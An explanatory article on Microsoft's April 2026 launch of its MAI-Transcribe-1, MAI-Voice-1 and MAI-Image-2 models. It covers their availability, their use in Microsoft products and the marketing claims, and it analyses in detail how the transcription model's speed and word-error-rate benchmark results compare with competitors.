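# Microsoft's April 2026 release of MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2

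## What did Microsoft release on 2 April 2026?

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft gave outside developers access to three artificial intelligence models. MAI-Transcribe-1 turns recorded speech into text, MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech, and MAI-Image-2 makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft AI (MAI), the division under Mustafa Suleyman that develops the company's own models, built all three. At the time, Microsoft still relied heavily on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

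Microsoft announced the models in several posts on the same day. The main one, Suleyman's *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (2026), promoted them as "Better, faster, and cheaper than our competitors." Moneypenny's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) gave developers the practical details, and Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) covered only transcription. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also announced the release on social media, in a post that TestingCatalog (2026) reproduced. The posts are inconsistent in places, including on details that bear on how finished the models were.

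VentureBeat called the three "foundational AI models". A foundation model is usually a large model trained on broad data that many different products can build on. The term fits a little loosely here, because each of the three does one kind of conversion and none can answer questions or reason about a document. Microsoft AI had used the term for a different kind of model in August 2025, when it described MAI-1-preview, which writes text, as its first foundation model trained from start to finish.

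### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the technical facts come from the model cards Microsoft published, one for each model. A model card is a short document that describes what a model does, how its developer tested it and what its limits are.

MAI-Transcribe-1 takes a WAV, MP3 or FLAC file and returns the transcribed text and the length of the recording. VentureBeat reported a file size limit of 200 MB at launch. The model detects the spoken language automatically. Microsoft advertised 25 languages, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) lists only 24. The missing one is probably Norwegian, which Microsoft's later documentation lists as supported.

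At launch the model could transcribe only finished recordings, in batch mode. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new high-speed voice and image models* (2026) gave audiobooks as an example. Microsoft AI listed live transcription as a future feature, along with diarization (marking who said what) and context biasing, which lets a customer supply unusual names or terms in advance. The batch-only limit seems inconsistent with the marketing. Moneypenny recommended the model for real-time captions at large events, and Microsoft AI's model card suggested that call centers could transcribe calls in real time, then ruled real-time transcription out of scope on the next page. As a workaround for live captions, the card suggests cutting the audio into chunks and transcribing them during the event.

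MAI-Voice-1 takes plain text, or text with SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language) tags that control how the voice reads it, and returns an audio file in a format such as MP3 or WAV. The customer either picks a voice from a library that Microsoft has licensed or, with Microsoft's approval, supplies a short recording of a real person for the model to match. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), the model supported only English at launch, with more than ten other languages due "soon".

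MAI-Image-2 takes a written prompt of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) gives the maximum image size as 1024 by 1024 pixels. It lists text as the only input, so a customer could not give the model a photograph to edit. Microsoft also measures the output images in tokens and bills for them on that basis.

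### Where developers could use the models

Microsoft Foundry is a service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where developers find AI models, call them from their own software and pay for what they use. Microsoft's own models are a small part of the selection. VentureBeat noted that Foundry also offers OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. The two speech models also run through Azure Speech, a Microsoft service that already had more than 700 voices.

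MAI Playground is a website for trying the models before writing any code. Visitors could speak, record or upload audio there, or type a prompt for a picture. At the April launch it was open only in the United States. Foundry had no such restriction, and customers anywhere could use MAI-Transcribe-1 if they set up their speech resource in the East US or West US Azure region. MAI-Voice-1 was available in Central US, Japan West and Sweden Central. Microsoft was pitching the two models as a complete set of parts for voice agents (software that listens and answers aloud). Because they had no region in common, anyone who built an agent with both in April would apparently have needed resources in two regions.

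Moneypenny described all three models as being in public preview, meaning that customers could use them before Microsoft declared them generally available. Suleyman's post, at least in its current form, does not mention the preview and describes the models only as "available now". Microsoft's documentation for the MAI-Transcribe models warns that the preview comes without a service-level agreement, the usual contractual promise of reliability, and advises against using it for production workloads, meaning the systems that a business and its customers depend on. On launch day, Moneypenny had called the speech models "designed for production use". The two statements can both be true, but a cautious customer would follow the documentation. A successor, announced in Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), also entered public preview, on 3 December 2026.

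### One new model and two older ones

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft released one new model, MAI-Transcribe-1, and made two existing ones, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2, broadly available to developers for the first time, as GeekWire correctly reported. Some reports presented all three as new, including SiliconANGLE's, which said they all debuted that day.

Microsoft AI had first released MAI-Voice-1 seven months earlier, on 28 August 2025, announcing it in *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025). The model was already producing the audio for Copilot Daily and Copilot Podcasts, two features of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The public could also try it in Copilot Labs, a site for experiments. The April release added access through Foundry and the option of a custom voice.

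MAI-Image-2 had been on the Playground since 19 March 2026. In its announcement that month, *Introducing MAI Image 2*, Microsoft AI said that the model was beginning to reach Copilot and Bing Image Creator. It gave direct access through an API (the interface by which one program calls another) only to selected customers, such as the marketing group WPP, and promised to open the model to every developer on Foundry "soon", which it did in April. The Playground was also available before April. The Decoder reported in March that access to it depended on the user's region, although Microsoft AI called it "newly launched" in the April post on transcription.

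Several of the selling points also predated the launch. Microsoft AI had claimed in August 2025 that MAI-Voice-1 could generate a minute of audio in under a second, and MAI-Image-2's third place on a public leaderboard dates from the March announcement.

Before April, a company that liked the voice in Copilot could not buy it for its own app. Microsoft said in a press statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft now has an AI that can turn hours of audio* that MAI models were now broadly available for commercial use for the first time.

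### Use in Microsoft's own products

Microsoft's own products were the first to use the models. Moneypenny wrote that the three models were "already powering" Copilot, Bing, PowerPoint and Azure Speech. Suleyman and the transcription team were more cautious, and in several cases described phased rollouts, in which a feature reaches some users before others. The table follows the more cautious account where the two differ.

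| Model | Product | Status on 2 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Copilot Voice mode (spoken conversation with the assistant) | Phased rollout |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Copilot dictation | In use, as a new feature |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | Microsoft Teams (meeting transcripts) | Phased rollout |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Copilot Daily and Podcasts | In use since August 2025 |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Copilot Audio Expressions (an audio creation tool) | In use |
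| MAI-Image-2 | Copilot | In use |
| MAI-Image-2 | Bing and PowerPoint | Phased rollout |

Even "phased rollout" may overstate how widely Microsoft had deployed the transcription model. GeekWire and VentureBeat both reported that Microsoft was testing it in Copilot and Teams, which could mean a trial with few or no users outside the company. In the Dow Jones report *Microsoft Releases AI Models for Transcription, Voice and Image Generation*, Cloonan (2026) wrote more generally that Microsoft was working to deploy the models in its consumer and commercial products. None of the launch posts gives user numbers for any of the models.

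### What Microsoft claimed

The claims below are Microsoft's own, from the launch posts and from an interview that Suleyman gave VentureBeat ahead of the announcement.

- MAI-Transcribe-1 is the most accurate transcription model in the world across 25 languages. The measure is the average word error rate, the share of words that a transcript gets wrong, on FLEURS, a public set of recorded sentences. VentureBeat reported the average as 3.8% and SiliconANGLE as 3.9%.
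- It transcribes recordings 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast, Microsoft's existing service.
- It needs about half the GPU capacity of leading rivals. GPUs are the chips on which AI models run, and a large part of what it costs to run them.
- MAI-Voice-1 generates 60 seconds of speech in one second, and on a single GPU. The speech sounds natural, carries emotion and keeps the same voice over long recordings.
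- MAI-Image-2 belongs to one of the top three model families on Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous outputs they prefer.
- It generates images at least twice as fast, at similar quality.
- MAI-Transcribe-1 has the best price-performance of any large cloud provider. Suleyman went further in the interview and said that all three models would be the cheapest from any of the largest cloud companies, naming Amazon and Google. Prices started at $0.36 per hour of audio, $22 per million characters of text to be spoken and, for images, $5 per million tokens of prompt plus $33 per million tokens of output.

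"Most accurate across 25 languages" refers to the model's average accuracy. In a footnote, Suleyman wrote that it ranked first in 11 of the languages, and that in the other 14 it beat OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 every time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash in 11. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) reported the narrower claim that the model led in 11 of the 25. Microsoft was also inconsistent about which Google model it had tested. The transcription post names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the model card and the footnote name Gemini 3.1 Flash.

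Suleyman explains in another footnote that the 25 languages are the ones people use most in Microsoft's products. Windows Central incorrectly described them as 25 of the world's most spoken languages. Microsoft's list includes Danish and Finnish, which have about six million speakers each, but not Bengali, which has well over 200 million.

Suleyman attributed the doubled speed of MAI-Image-2 to data from real use in Foundry and Copilot but did not write what the model was faster than. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE both took the comparison to be with Microsoft's previous image generator, which seems the most likely reading. If so, Microsoft was comparing the model with its own earlier work, as it did for the 2.5-fold gain in transcription, and not with a competitor's.

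### The edit of 9 June 2026

Suleyman's announcement now carries a note that Microsoft updated it on 9 June 2026. The note does not list the changes, so readers have to work them out from copies and press reports of the original.

The clearest change to the post is the removal of a US-only restriction on the Playground. TechFeed's *Today we're announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, an aggregator's copy of part of the earlier version, ends its invitation to try the models in the Playground with "(US only)". IT Brief New Zealand's *Microsoft launches three new MAI AI models for Foundry* (2026), published on 7 April, also described the Playground as available in the US. The current page has the same invitation without the restriction, presumably because Microsoft had opened the site to other countries, though the page gives no date for that. The post's title has also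 changed from "Today we're announcing" to "Announcing".

The page's substance seems unchanged. Its current prices match those in TechFeed's copy, its speed figures match those IT Brief New Zealand repeated in April, and its footnote about 11 languages matches almost word for word the one Moneypenny attached to the Foundry post on launch day. TechFeed kept only part of the text, so smaller edits elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

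The timing suggests routine upkeep. Suleyman (2026) announced seven more MAI models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* on 2 June. Microsoft revised that post on 8 June and this one on 9 June.

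## How does MAI-Transcribe-1 turn speech into text, and how fast is it?

Microsoft has published little about how MAI-Transcribe-1 works. What it has disclosed matches the general design of Whisper, the OpenAI model Microsoft used as a comparison. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper in enough detail to follow a recording from sound wave to text.

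### From sound wave to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of the sound wave at one instant. Whisper uses 16,000 numbers per second and processes audio in 30-second segments, so a full segment has 480,000 numbers.

Software then converts the segment into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud the sound is at each pitch and each moment. It analyzes the audio in overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. In each slice, it measures the loudness of 80 bands of pitch, which are narrower for low pitches than for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Thirty seconds of audio produces a grid 3,000 columns wide and 80 rows high.

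The spectrogram goes into the encoder, a neural network that interprets the sounds. The encoder first halves the number of columns, so that each position covers 20 milliseconds, and then passes them through a stack of transformer layers. There, each position can use information from every other position in the segment. This helps because 20 milliseconds of speech is usually ambiguous alone. The same vowel looks different next to different consonants, and the rest of a word often helps identify a syllable that noise has covered.

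A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the calculation as:

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the next token, *y<sub><i</sub>* is the tokens written so far, *h* is the encoder's output and *c* is a prompt, a set of tokens that specify the decoder's task. The decoder uses *y<sub><i</sub>*, *h* and *c* to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the simplest version, it adds the most probable token to the transcript and repeats the calculation until the most probable token is an end marker.

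Because each choice depends partly on the words already written, the decoder is also a language model. "Their" and "there" sound the same, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one to write. But the decoder can also write something plausible that nobody said. During development, Radford and colleagues found that Whisper tended to insert speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts included speakers' names, so the model learned to predict them even when nothing in the audio indicated them. Brief extra training on transcripts without these names fixed the problem.

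Whisper's decoder also does several jobs that older systems left to separate programs. Before the first word, it predicts a token for which of 99 languages the recording is in. Other tokens set whether it transcribes the speech or translates it into English, and whether it marks when phrases start and end.

### What Microsoft has disclosed about the design

VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI* reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 combines a transformer-based text decoder with a "bi-directional" audio encoder, and no further detail about the architecture is public. A bidirectional encoder uses the sound both before and after each moment, as Whisper's does.

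Microsoft trained MAI-Transcribe-1 on a mix of human-curated transcripts and machine-transcribed audio, according to The AI Economy's newsletter article *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model* (2026). For the first version of OpenAI's Whisper, Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and tried to filter out machine-written transcripts, because they feared the model would learn the mistakes and odd formatting of older systems. But *DiCoW* (2025), a paper on adapting Whisper to recordings with several speakers, describes a later version that OpenAI trained on 1 million hours of loosely labeled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model.

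Microsoft's mix is therefore fairly ordinary, but the quality of machine transcripts depends on the system that made them, which Microsoft has not named. The model card and launch posts also don't give the model's size, the hours of audio, the sources of the recordings or how they were divided among the 25 languages. Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people built the audio model, and that most of its gains in speed, efficiency and accuracy came from the architecture and the data. Microsoft has disclosed little about either, so outsiders who test the model can only guess why it performs as it does.

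### Sending a recording and reading the reply

Developers use MAI-Transcribe-1 through an interface called LLM Speech. Microsoft's *LLM Speech for speech transcription and translation* describes LLM Speech as a speech model improved by a large language model. With the interface's standard model, customers can write prompts to change the transcript's style or draw attention to particular phrases. The MAI models do not accept those prompts, according to Microsoft's separate documentation for them.

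A request consists of an audio file and a short block of settings that names the model. At launch, the file could be up to 200 MB, enough for almost three and a half hours of MP3 audio at 128 kilobits per second but only about 19 minutes of CD-quality stereo WAV. Microsoft later raised the limit to 300 MB. The AI Economy reported that the Playground accepted only 10 MB at launch, or about ten minutes of the same MP3 audio.

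The automatic language detection can apparently follow a speaker who changes language partway through. In one of Microsoft AI's launch demonstrations, a speaker starts in Spanish, switches to English when a colleague arrives and then returns to Spanish, and the transcript follows both switches. A customer who already knows the language can add a code such as "en" to restrict recognition to that language.

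The reply is in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. It contains the complete transcript, the length of the recording and a list of individual phrases. With the interface's standard model, the list gives each phrase's starting time, its duration and the timing of every word. In the sample reply on Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Transcribe-1, the list is empty. If real replies also had an empty list, a customer making subtitles, one of the uses on the card, would have had to work out the timing some other way.

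### How long does a one-hour meeting take?

*MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026), by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that the model transcribed about 69 seconds of audio per second of processing at launch. At that rate, a one-hour meeting would take about 52 seconds. A chart in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026), published two months later, gives 53 seconds for the same model. The two figures are close, so the speed seems well established.

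The claim that the model is 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast is harder to check, because neither Suleyman nor the transcription team published timings for Azure Fast or described the recordings they used. If the ratio held for the recordings that Artificial Analysis used, Azure Fast would run at about 28 times real time and need a little over two minutes for the one-hour meeting. That is plausible, but the estimate assumes Microsoft's ratio is correct.

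Artificial Analysis found MAI-Transcribe-1 to be the fastest of the five most accurate models on its leaderboard, though less accurate models could be faster. This comparison with competitors is more informative than one with an older Microsoft service.

The source of the speed is unclear, but Microsoft may have used a smaller decoder, as OpenAI did in the "turbo" version of Whisper. The encoder processes a segment once, but the decoder has to run again for every token it writes, so shrinking the decoder can save a lot of time. OpenAI cut Whisper's decoder from 32 layers to 4, and *DiCoW* reports that this did no significant harm to performance.

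### Why fast transcription is not live transcription

The 52-second figure applies to a recording of a meeting that has already ended. A transcription service can cut a long recording into pieces and process several at once. With live speech, even a fast model has to wait for each word to be spoken, so someone reading captions cares about the delay between hearing a word and seeing it on the screen.

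Microsoft's Foundry catalog entry for MAI-Transcribe-1 lists batch transcription as the model's purpose. In its launch post, however, Microsoft AI called the model a good choice for "real-time tasks" because of its low latency (short delay).

The model card suggests cutting audio into chunks for captions, which can partly close the gap. Suppose a captioning program sends the model a chunk every 10 seconds. The first word in each chunk is delayed 10 seconds while the rest of the chunk is recorded. The model then takes about 0.15 seconds to transcribe the chunk, at the speed Artificial Analysis measured, plus upload and network time. Nearly all of the delay comes from recording the chunk, so doubling the model's speed would save less than a tenth of a second.

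Shorter chunks reduce the delay but probably also reduce accuracy somewhat, because a cut can fall in the middle of a word and the encoder has less surrounding sound. The program can overlap the chunks and merge the results, but must then send some of the audio twice. Each chunk is also a separate request. Whisper can take the text of the previous segment as context for the next one, which helps with ambiguous words. MAI-Transcribe-1 accepts no prompt, so a customer has no obvious way to do the same, and without that context the spelling of a name could easily change from one caption to the next.

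Captions that run several seconds late may be tolerable for a webinar. The call-center use is harder to defend, because the card mentions chunks in its entry for captions but not in its entry for call centers. The call-center wording may come from another product, since Microsoft's general page on speech to text describes the same use in almost the same words, but for Azure's real-time service, which does accept live audio.

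Voice agents suit a batch model better, because the software can wait until the user stops talking and then send the whole turn. A five-second question would need less than a tenth of a second of processing. Microsoft's documentation explains how to use the MAI-Transcribe models in this or a similar way through Voice Live, its interface for spoken conversations with software.

### When the missing features arrived

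MAI-Transcribe-1 never got real-time transcription, diarization or context biasing, which all arrived in later models within six months of its launch. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Transcribe-2 for Faster, Cheaper Transcription* (2026) reports that Microsoft deprecated MAI-Transcribe-1 in late August 2026. Two of the three features did not yet exist in any MAI model at that point.

| Model | Release date | Time for one hour of audio | Relevant additions |
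|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 2 April 2026 | About 52 seconds | None |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 2 June 2026 | Under 15 seconds | Context biasing |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 3 September 2026 | About 10 seconds | Diarization, timing of each word |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 1 October 2026 | Works live | Real-time transcription |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | 3 December 2026 | Under 6 seconds | Longer lists for context biasing, better diarization |

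The times for the later models come from Microsoft, but Artificial Analysis has measured at least one of them. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* reported that Artificial Analysis measured MAI-Transcribe-2 at 410.7 times real time, or just under nine seconds for an hour of audio. That is slightly faster than Microsoft's own figure. Microsoft attributes the gains since April to better handling of long recordings but doesn't explain what it changed.

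From version 1.5 onward, customers can use **context biasing**, which means supplying a list of expected terms that the model becomes more likely to choose when the audio fits. Without such a list, product names and unusual personal names can go wrong. In the Spanish office demonstration from Microsoft's launch material, the speaker apparently mentions MAI-Transcribe-1, and the transcript reads "my transcribe one". In Microsoft's example of a meeting, the model wrote the names Aoife and Xochitl as "Oif" and "Societal" without a list, but spelled both correctly when the names were on one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) sets a limit of 200 terms, and Microsoft raised this to 10,000 in version 2.5, enough for a hospital's list of medications.

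Microsoft AI added **diarization**, which labels who is speaking, in version 2 (*MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model*, 2026). In the sample reply in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026), each phrase has a speaker number and a start time. The numbers only separate the voices, so the customer still has to work out that speaker 0 is, say, the doctor. Microsoft wrote in December that version 2.5 makes 66% fewer errors in assigning words to speakers in complex meetings.

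**Real-time transcription** took the longest and needed a separate model, which Microsoft AI introduced in *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026). A streaming model takes in audio while the person is still talking. 李 reported in *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Microsoft's model produces its first text just over 100 milliseconds after receiving audio, then corrects that text as more speech comes in. Artificial Analysis measured 0.13 seconds from the end of speech to the final transcript, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026). One competitor, Cartesia's Ink Preview, was slightly faster at about 0.11 seconds.

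Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*, lists diarization, word timing and context biasing as available only in the batch version, not in the streaming model. A call center that wants live transcripts with the agent and the customer labeled would have to get the labels from another source or wait for the call to end.

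## Was MAI-Transcribe-1 the most accurate transcription model?

MAI-Transcribe-1 had the lowest average error rate of five models in a test that Microsoft ran across 25 languages. It came fourth in an English test that Artificial Analysis published the same day. Suleyman had told VentureBeat that Microsoft's first models were "the very best in the world for transcription", which is more than either result supports.

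### Counting the errors in a transcript

Both tests use word error rate (WER). A person first writes out exactly what the speaker said, which gives a reference transcript. Software then compares the model's transcript with the reference and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would make the two match. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). With *S*, *D* and *I* for the number of each and *N* for the number of words in the reference, the formula is:

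$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "The nurse will call you back before nine on Monday", and the model writes "The nurse will call back before five on a Monday". The model left out "you", wrote "five" instead of "nine" and added "a". Three errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 30%.

Each mistake counts as one error, although the missing "you" is harmless and "five" could make the patient miss the call. A model with a slightly higher WER can therefore be more useful if most of its mistakes are in unimportant words. WER can also exceed 100%, because a model can insert any number of words that nobody said.

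Before comparing the transcripts, testers normalize them by removing differences in formatting. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* uses the example "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today." A model might write this in lower case without punctuation, with "i am" and "doctor" in full and the number as 25. A strict word-by-word comparison would find eight errors in nine words, an error rate of 89%, although the model recognized everything correctly. After normalization, the error rate is 0%.

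Normalization rules involve some judgment. Artificial Analysis removes "um" and "uh" and accepts both "colour" and "color", but it keeps the dollar sign in "$50" because losing it would change the meaning. Another tester could choose different rules and get a different WER from the same transcripts. Microsoft's launch posts and model card do not describe the rules it used.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai, three of Microsoft's 25 languages, normally have no spaces between words. Software can split the text into words, but two programs may split the same sentence differently, so testers usually count characters. When Radford and colleagues tested Whisper, they put a space after every character in these languages, so that each character counted as a word. This tends to give a lower error rate than counting words, because a two-character word with one wrong character counts as half wrong instead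 of entirely wrong. Microsoft describes its result for all 25 languages as a word error rate. If it counted characters for these three, as seems likely, its average combines word and character error rates.

### What FLEURS can and cannot measure

Microsoft used FLEURS, a public set of recordings that Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its sentences came from Wikinews, a travel guide and a collection of children's books, all originally in English. Professional translators had already put them into about 100 other languages for a test of machine translation. Conneau and colleagues took about 2,000 of these sentences and had up to three native speakers of each language read each one aloud. This produced about 12 hours of speech in each of 102 languages, with around 350 sentences per language reserved for testing.

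FLEURS is popular because it covers many languages that have few other public tests. It also uses the same sentences for every language, so no language is tested on easier material than another.

The main limitation of FLEURS is that its speakers read aloud, one at a time, from complete sentences that someone else wrote. In a real meeting, people interrupt each other, abandon sentences halfway and sit at different distances from the microphone, so a low error rate on FLEURS is weak evidence of accuracy in meetings. Outside English, the sentences are also translations of fairly formal prose, which may not resemble how people talk to a call center.

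In its launch post, Microsoft AI claimed "outstanding performance in noisy environments", but supported this only with three short demonstrations, set in a cafe, an office and a concert. It gave no error rates for these settings. The demonstrations show that the model can cope with some noise, but Microsoft AI could choose which clips to publish.

The test set is also small. If the average sentence has 20 words, 350 sentences contain 7,000 words. A gap of 0.1 percentage points between two models in one language would then be about seven words, or somewhat more if several people recorded the same sentences. A model could easily rank first in some languages because of a difference that small.

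Another problem is that FLEURS has been public since 2022, so developers may have trained models on it, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) cites the growing risk of such contamination as one reason for building a private test. Microsoft has not said whether MAI-Transcribe-1's training data included FLEURS recordings. Conneau and colleagues provided a separate portion of FLEURS for training. Using it would be legitimate, but it would still give a model practice with this style of speech.

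An average for a whole language can hide differences between its speakers. Academic audits of speech recognition services have found higher error rates for some groups, including speakers of African American English and people who stutter. Microsoft AI described MAI-Transcribe-1 as resilient to a wide range of accents but published no figures by accent.

### Microsoft's result: first on average among five models

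Microsoft compared its model with ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, a Google Gemini model, and OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and "GPT-Transcribe". The last was probably GPT-4o Transcribe. OpenAI released a model called GPT Transcribe only later, and The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* describes it as the replacement for the year-old GPT-4o Transcribe. In June 2026, Microsoft AI was still using the older model in its speed comparisons.

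Launch reports gave MAI-Transcribe-1's average error rate on FLEURS as either 3.8% or 3.9%. The better figure is 3.9%, because Microsoft says in *MAI-Transcribe-1.5*, a page about the next version, that the rate improved "from 3.9% to 3.7%". The 3.8% figure may also have come from Microsoft, since The AI Economy attributed it to the company on launch day. Different rounding or a small recalculation could explain the difference of one word in a thousand.

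"The most accurate transcription model in the world" is a broad claim to base on a comparison of five models. Microsoft left out at least two strong competitors, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral's Voxtral Small, which both did slightly better than MAI-Transcribe-1 in Artificial Analysis's English test. Without their results on FLEURS, Microsoft could not know that its model was the best in the world. In a post for developers, Moneypenny claimed only "competitive accuracy" in the main text and mentioned the model's first place on FLEURS in a footnote.

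### How often did competitors win?

According to that footnote, which Suleyman also used, the model came first in only 11 of the 25 languages. Of the other 14, it beat Whisper in all and Gemini in 11. Microsoft gave no such counts for Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe, but readers can partly work them out.

Some other model was ahead in each of those 14 languages. In 11 of them it was neither Whisper nor Gemini, so it must have been Scribe v2 or GPT-Transcribe. In the remaining three, Gemini was ahead, and one or both of the other two may have been as well. (This ignores exact ties.) The results by competitor are therefore:

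| Competitor | Languages in which MAI-Transcribe-1 was more accurate |
|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | All 25 |
| Gemini | 22 of 25 |
| Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe | Both beaten in at most 14 of 25 |

The footnote gives the counts for the two competitors that Microsoft's model did well against. Scribe v2 was probably the stronger of the other two, since it was well ahead of OpenAI's models in English. It could have beaten MAI-Transcribe-1 in as many as 14 languages, which would be a majority.

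A model can lose in most languages and still have the best average if it loses by small margins and wins by larger ones. Suppose a competitor's error rate were 0.3 percentage points lower than Microsoft's in 14 languages and 1 point higher in the other 11. Microsoft's average error rate would be about 0.27 points lower. That consistency is valuable to a company that transcribes calls in many languages. A company that works only in German needs the German result, since choosing by the average could leave it with the wrong model.

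MAI-Transcribe-1 led in 11 of the 25 languages, more than any other model but fewer than half. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor* incorrectly reported that it led in most of them.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash or Flash-Lite?

Microsoft's launch documents mention two Google models, Flash and Flash-Lite, but Microsoft almost certainly tested Flash-Lite. The Decoder's caption for Microsoft's chart lists Flash-Lite, and Microsoft AI used "Gemini-flash-lite" again in the results for its next model. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Gemini 3 Flash in November 2026, but no Gemini 3.1 Flash. "Flash" in the footnote and Microsoft AI's model card is probably a careless abbreviation of "Flash-Lite".

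The distinction matters because Flash-Lite is a smaller model. Its English error rate on the November leaderboard was 3.4%, against 2.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this gap may come from the settings, since Artificial Analysis ran Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning and the other two with high reasoning. Even so, beating Flash-Lite in 22 of 25 languages is less impressive than beating Google's best model in as many.

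Flash-Lite was still a reasonable model to include, because many customers with large archives would not consider Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning, which runs at only about nine times real time on the same leaderboard. But that argument is about value for money and does not support Microsoft's claim about accuracy.

### An independent test in English

The AA-WER index, from Artificial Analysis, covers about eight hours of English speech in three datasets:

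- **AA-AgentTalk** counts for half of the score. It has 469 recordings of people reading scripts of the kind of thing a customer might say to a voice agent, with 17 groups of accents. About 30% of the recordings have background noise. Artificial Analysis keeps this dataset private so that developers cannot train on it.
- **VoxPopuli** counts for a quarter and consists of 628 short clips from the European Parliament.
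- **Earnings22** counts for the last quarter. It has just six recordings of companies discussing their results with investors, each 14 to 22 minutes long, with technical language and overlapping speakers.

Artificial Analysis corrected the reference transcripts of two public datasets, VoxPopuli and Earnings22, by hand before using them. One parliamentary transcript had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so a model that got the phrase right was marked wrong. After the corrections, the average model's error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. Both drops are larger than the best model's error rate on the corrected version. If FLEURS has similar mistakes, some of the errors counted in Microsoft's 3.9% may be mistakes in the reference transcripts.

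On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported an AA-WER of 3.0% for MAI-Transcribe-1, which put it fourth. The table below converts error rates into errors per hour of speech at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour. The first four rates are from launch day. Whisper's is from a February ranking that The Decoder reported, and the other two are from the November leaderboard, after small changes to the scoring.

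| Model | AA-WER | Errors per hour of speech | In Microsoft's FLEURS comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.3% | 207 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 2.9% | 261 | No |
| Voxtral Small | 2.9% | 261 | No |
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 3.0% | 270 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.4% | 306 | Yes |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0% | 360 | Probably |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 4.2% | 378 | Yes |

MAI-Transcribe-1 made about one more error per minute than Scribe v2, which someone correcting transcripts all day would probably notice. It made only nine more errors per hour than the two models just above it. That difference of 0.1 points is about 70 words over the whole eight-hour test, so second, third and fourth place were practically tied.

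This test has weaknesses too. Half of the score comes from people reading scripts, as in FLEURS, and a quarter depends on six recordings. Artificial Analysis also asks for a verbatim transcript, including repeated words such as "the the", so a model that tidies up speech gets a worse score. It prompts models that accept written instructions, such as Gemini, to transcribe verbatim, but MAI-Transcribe-1 accepts no prompt, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

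### Why the two rankings are compatible

The two tests agree more than the model's first and fourth places suggest. MAI-Transcribe-1 beat Whisper, OpenAI's newer model and Flash-Lite in both. Of the three models ahead of it in English, two were not in Microsoft's comparison. Only Scribe v2 switched places with Microsoft's model, with a worse average on FLEURS and a clearly better score on AA-WER.

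Language is the most likely reason for that reversal. AA-WER tests only English, which is one of 25 languages in Microsoft's average and so presumably counts for 4% of it. Scribe v2 could be the best model in English and several other languages but still have a higher average error rate because it does badly in a few. The type of speech may also matter, since Scribe v2 had the lowest error rate in February on both the private recordings and the investor calls.

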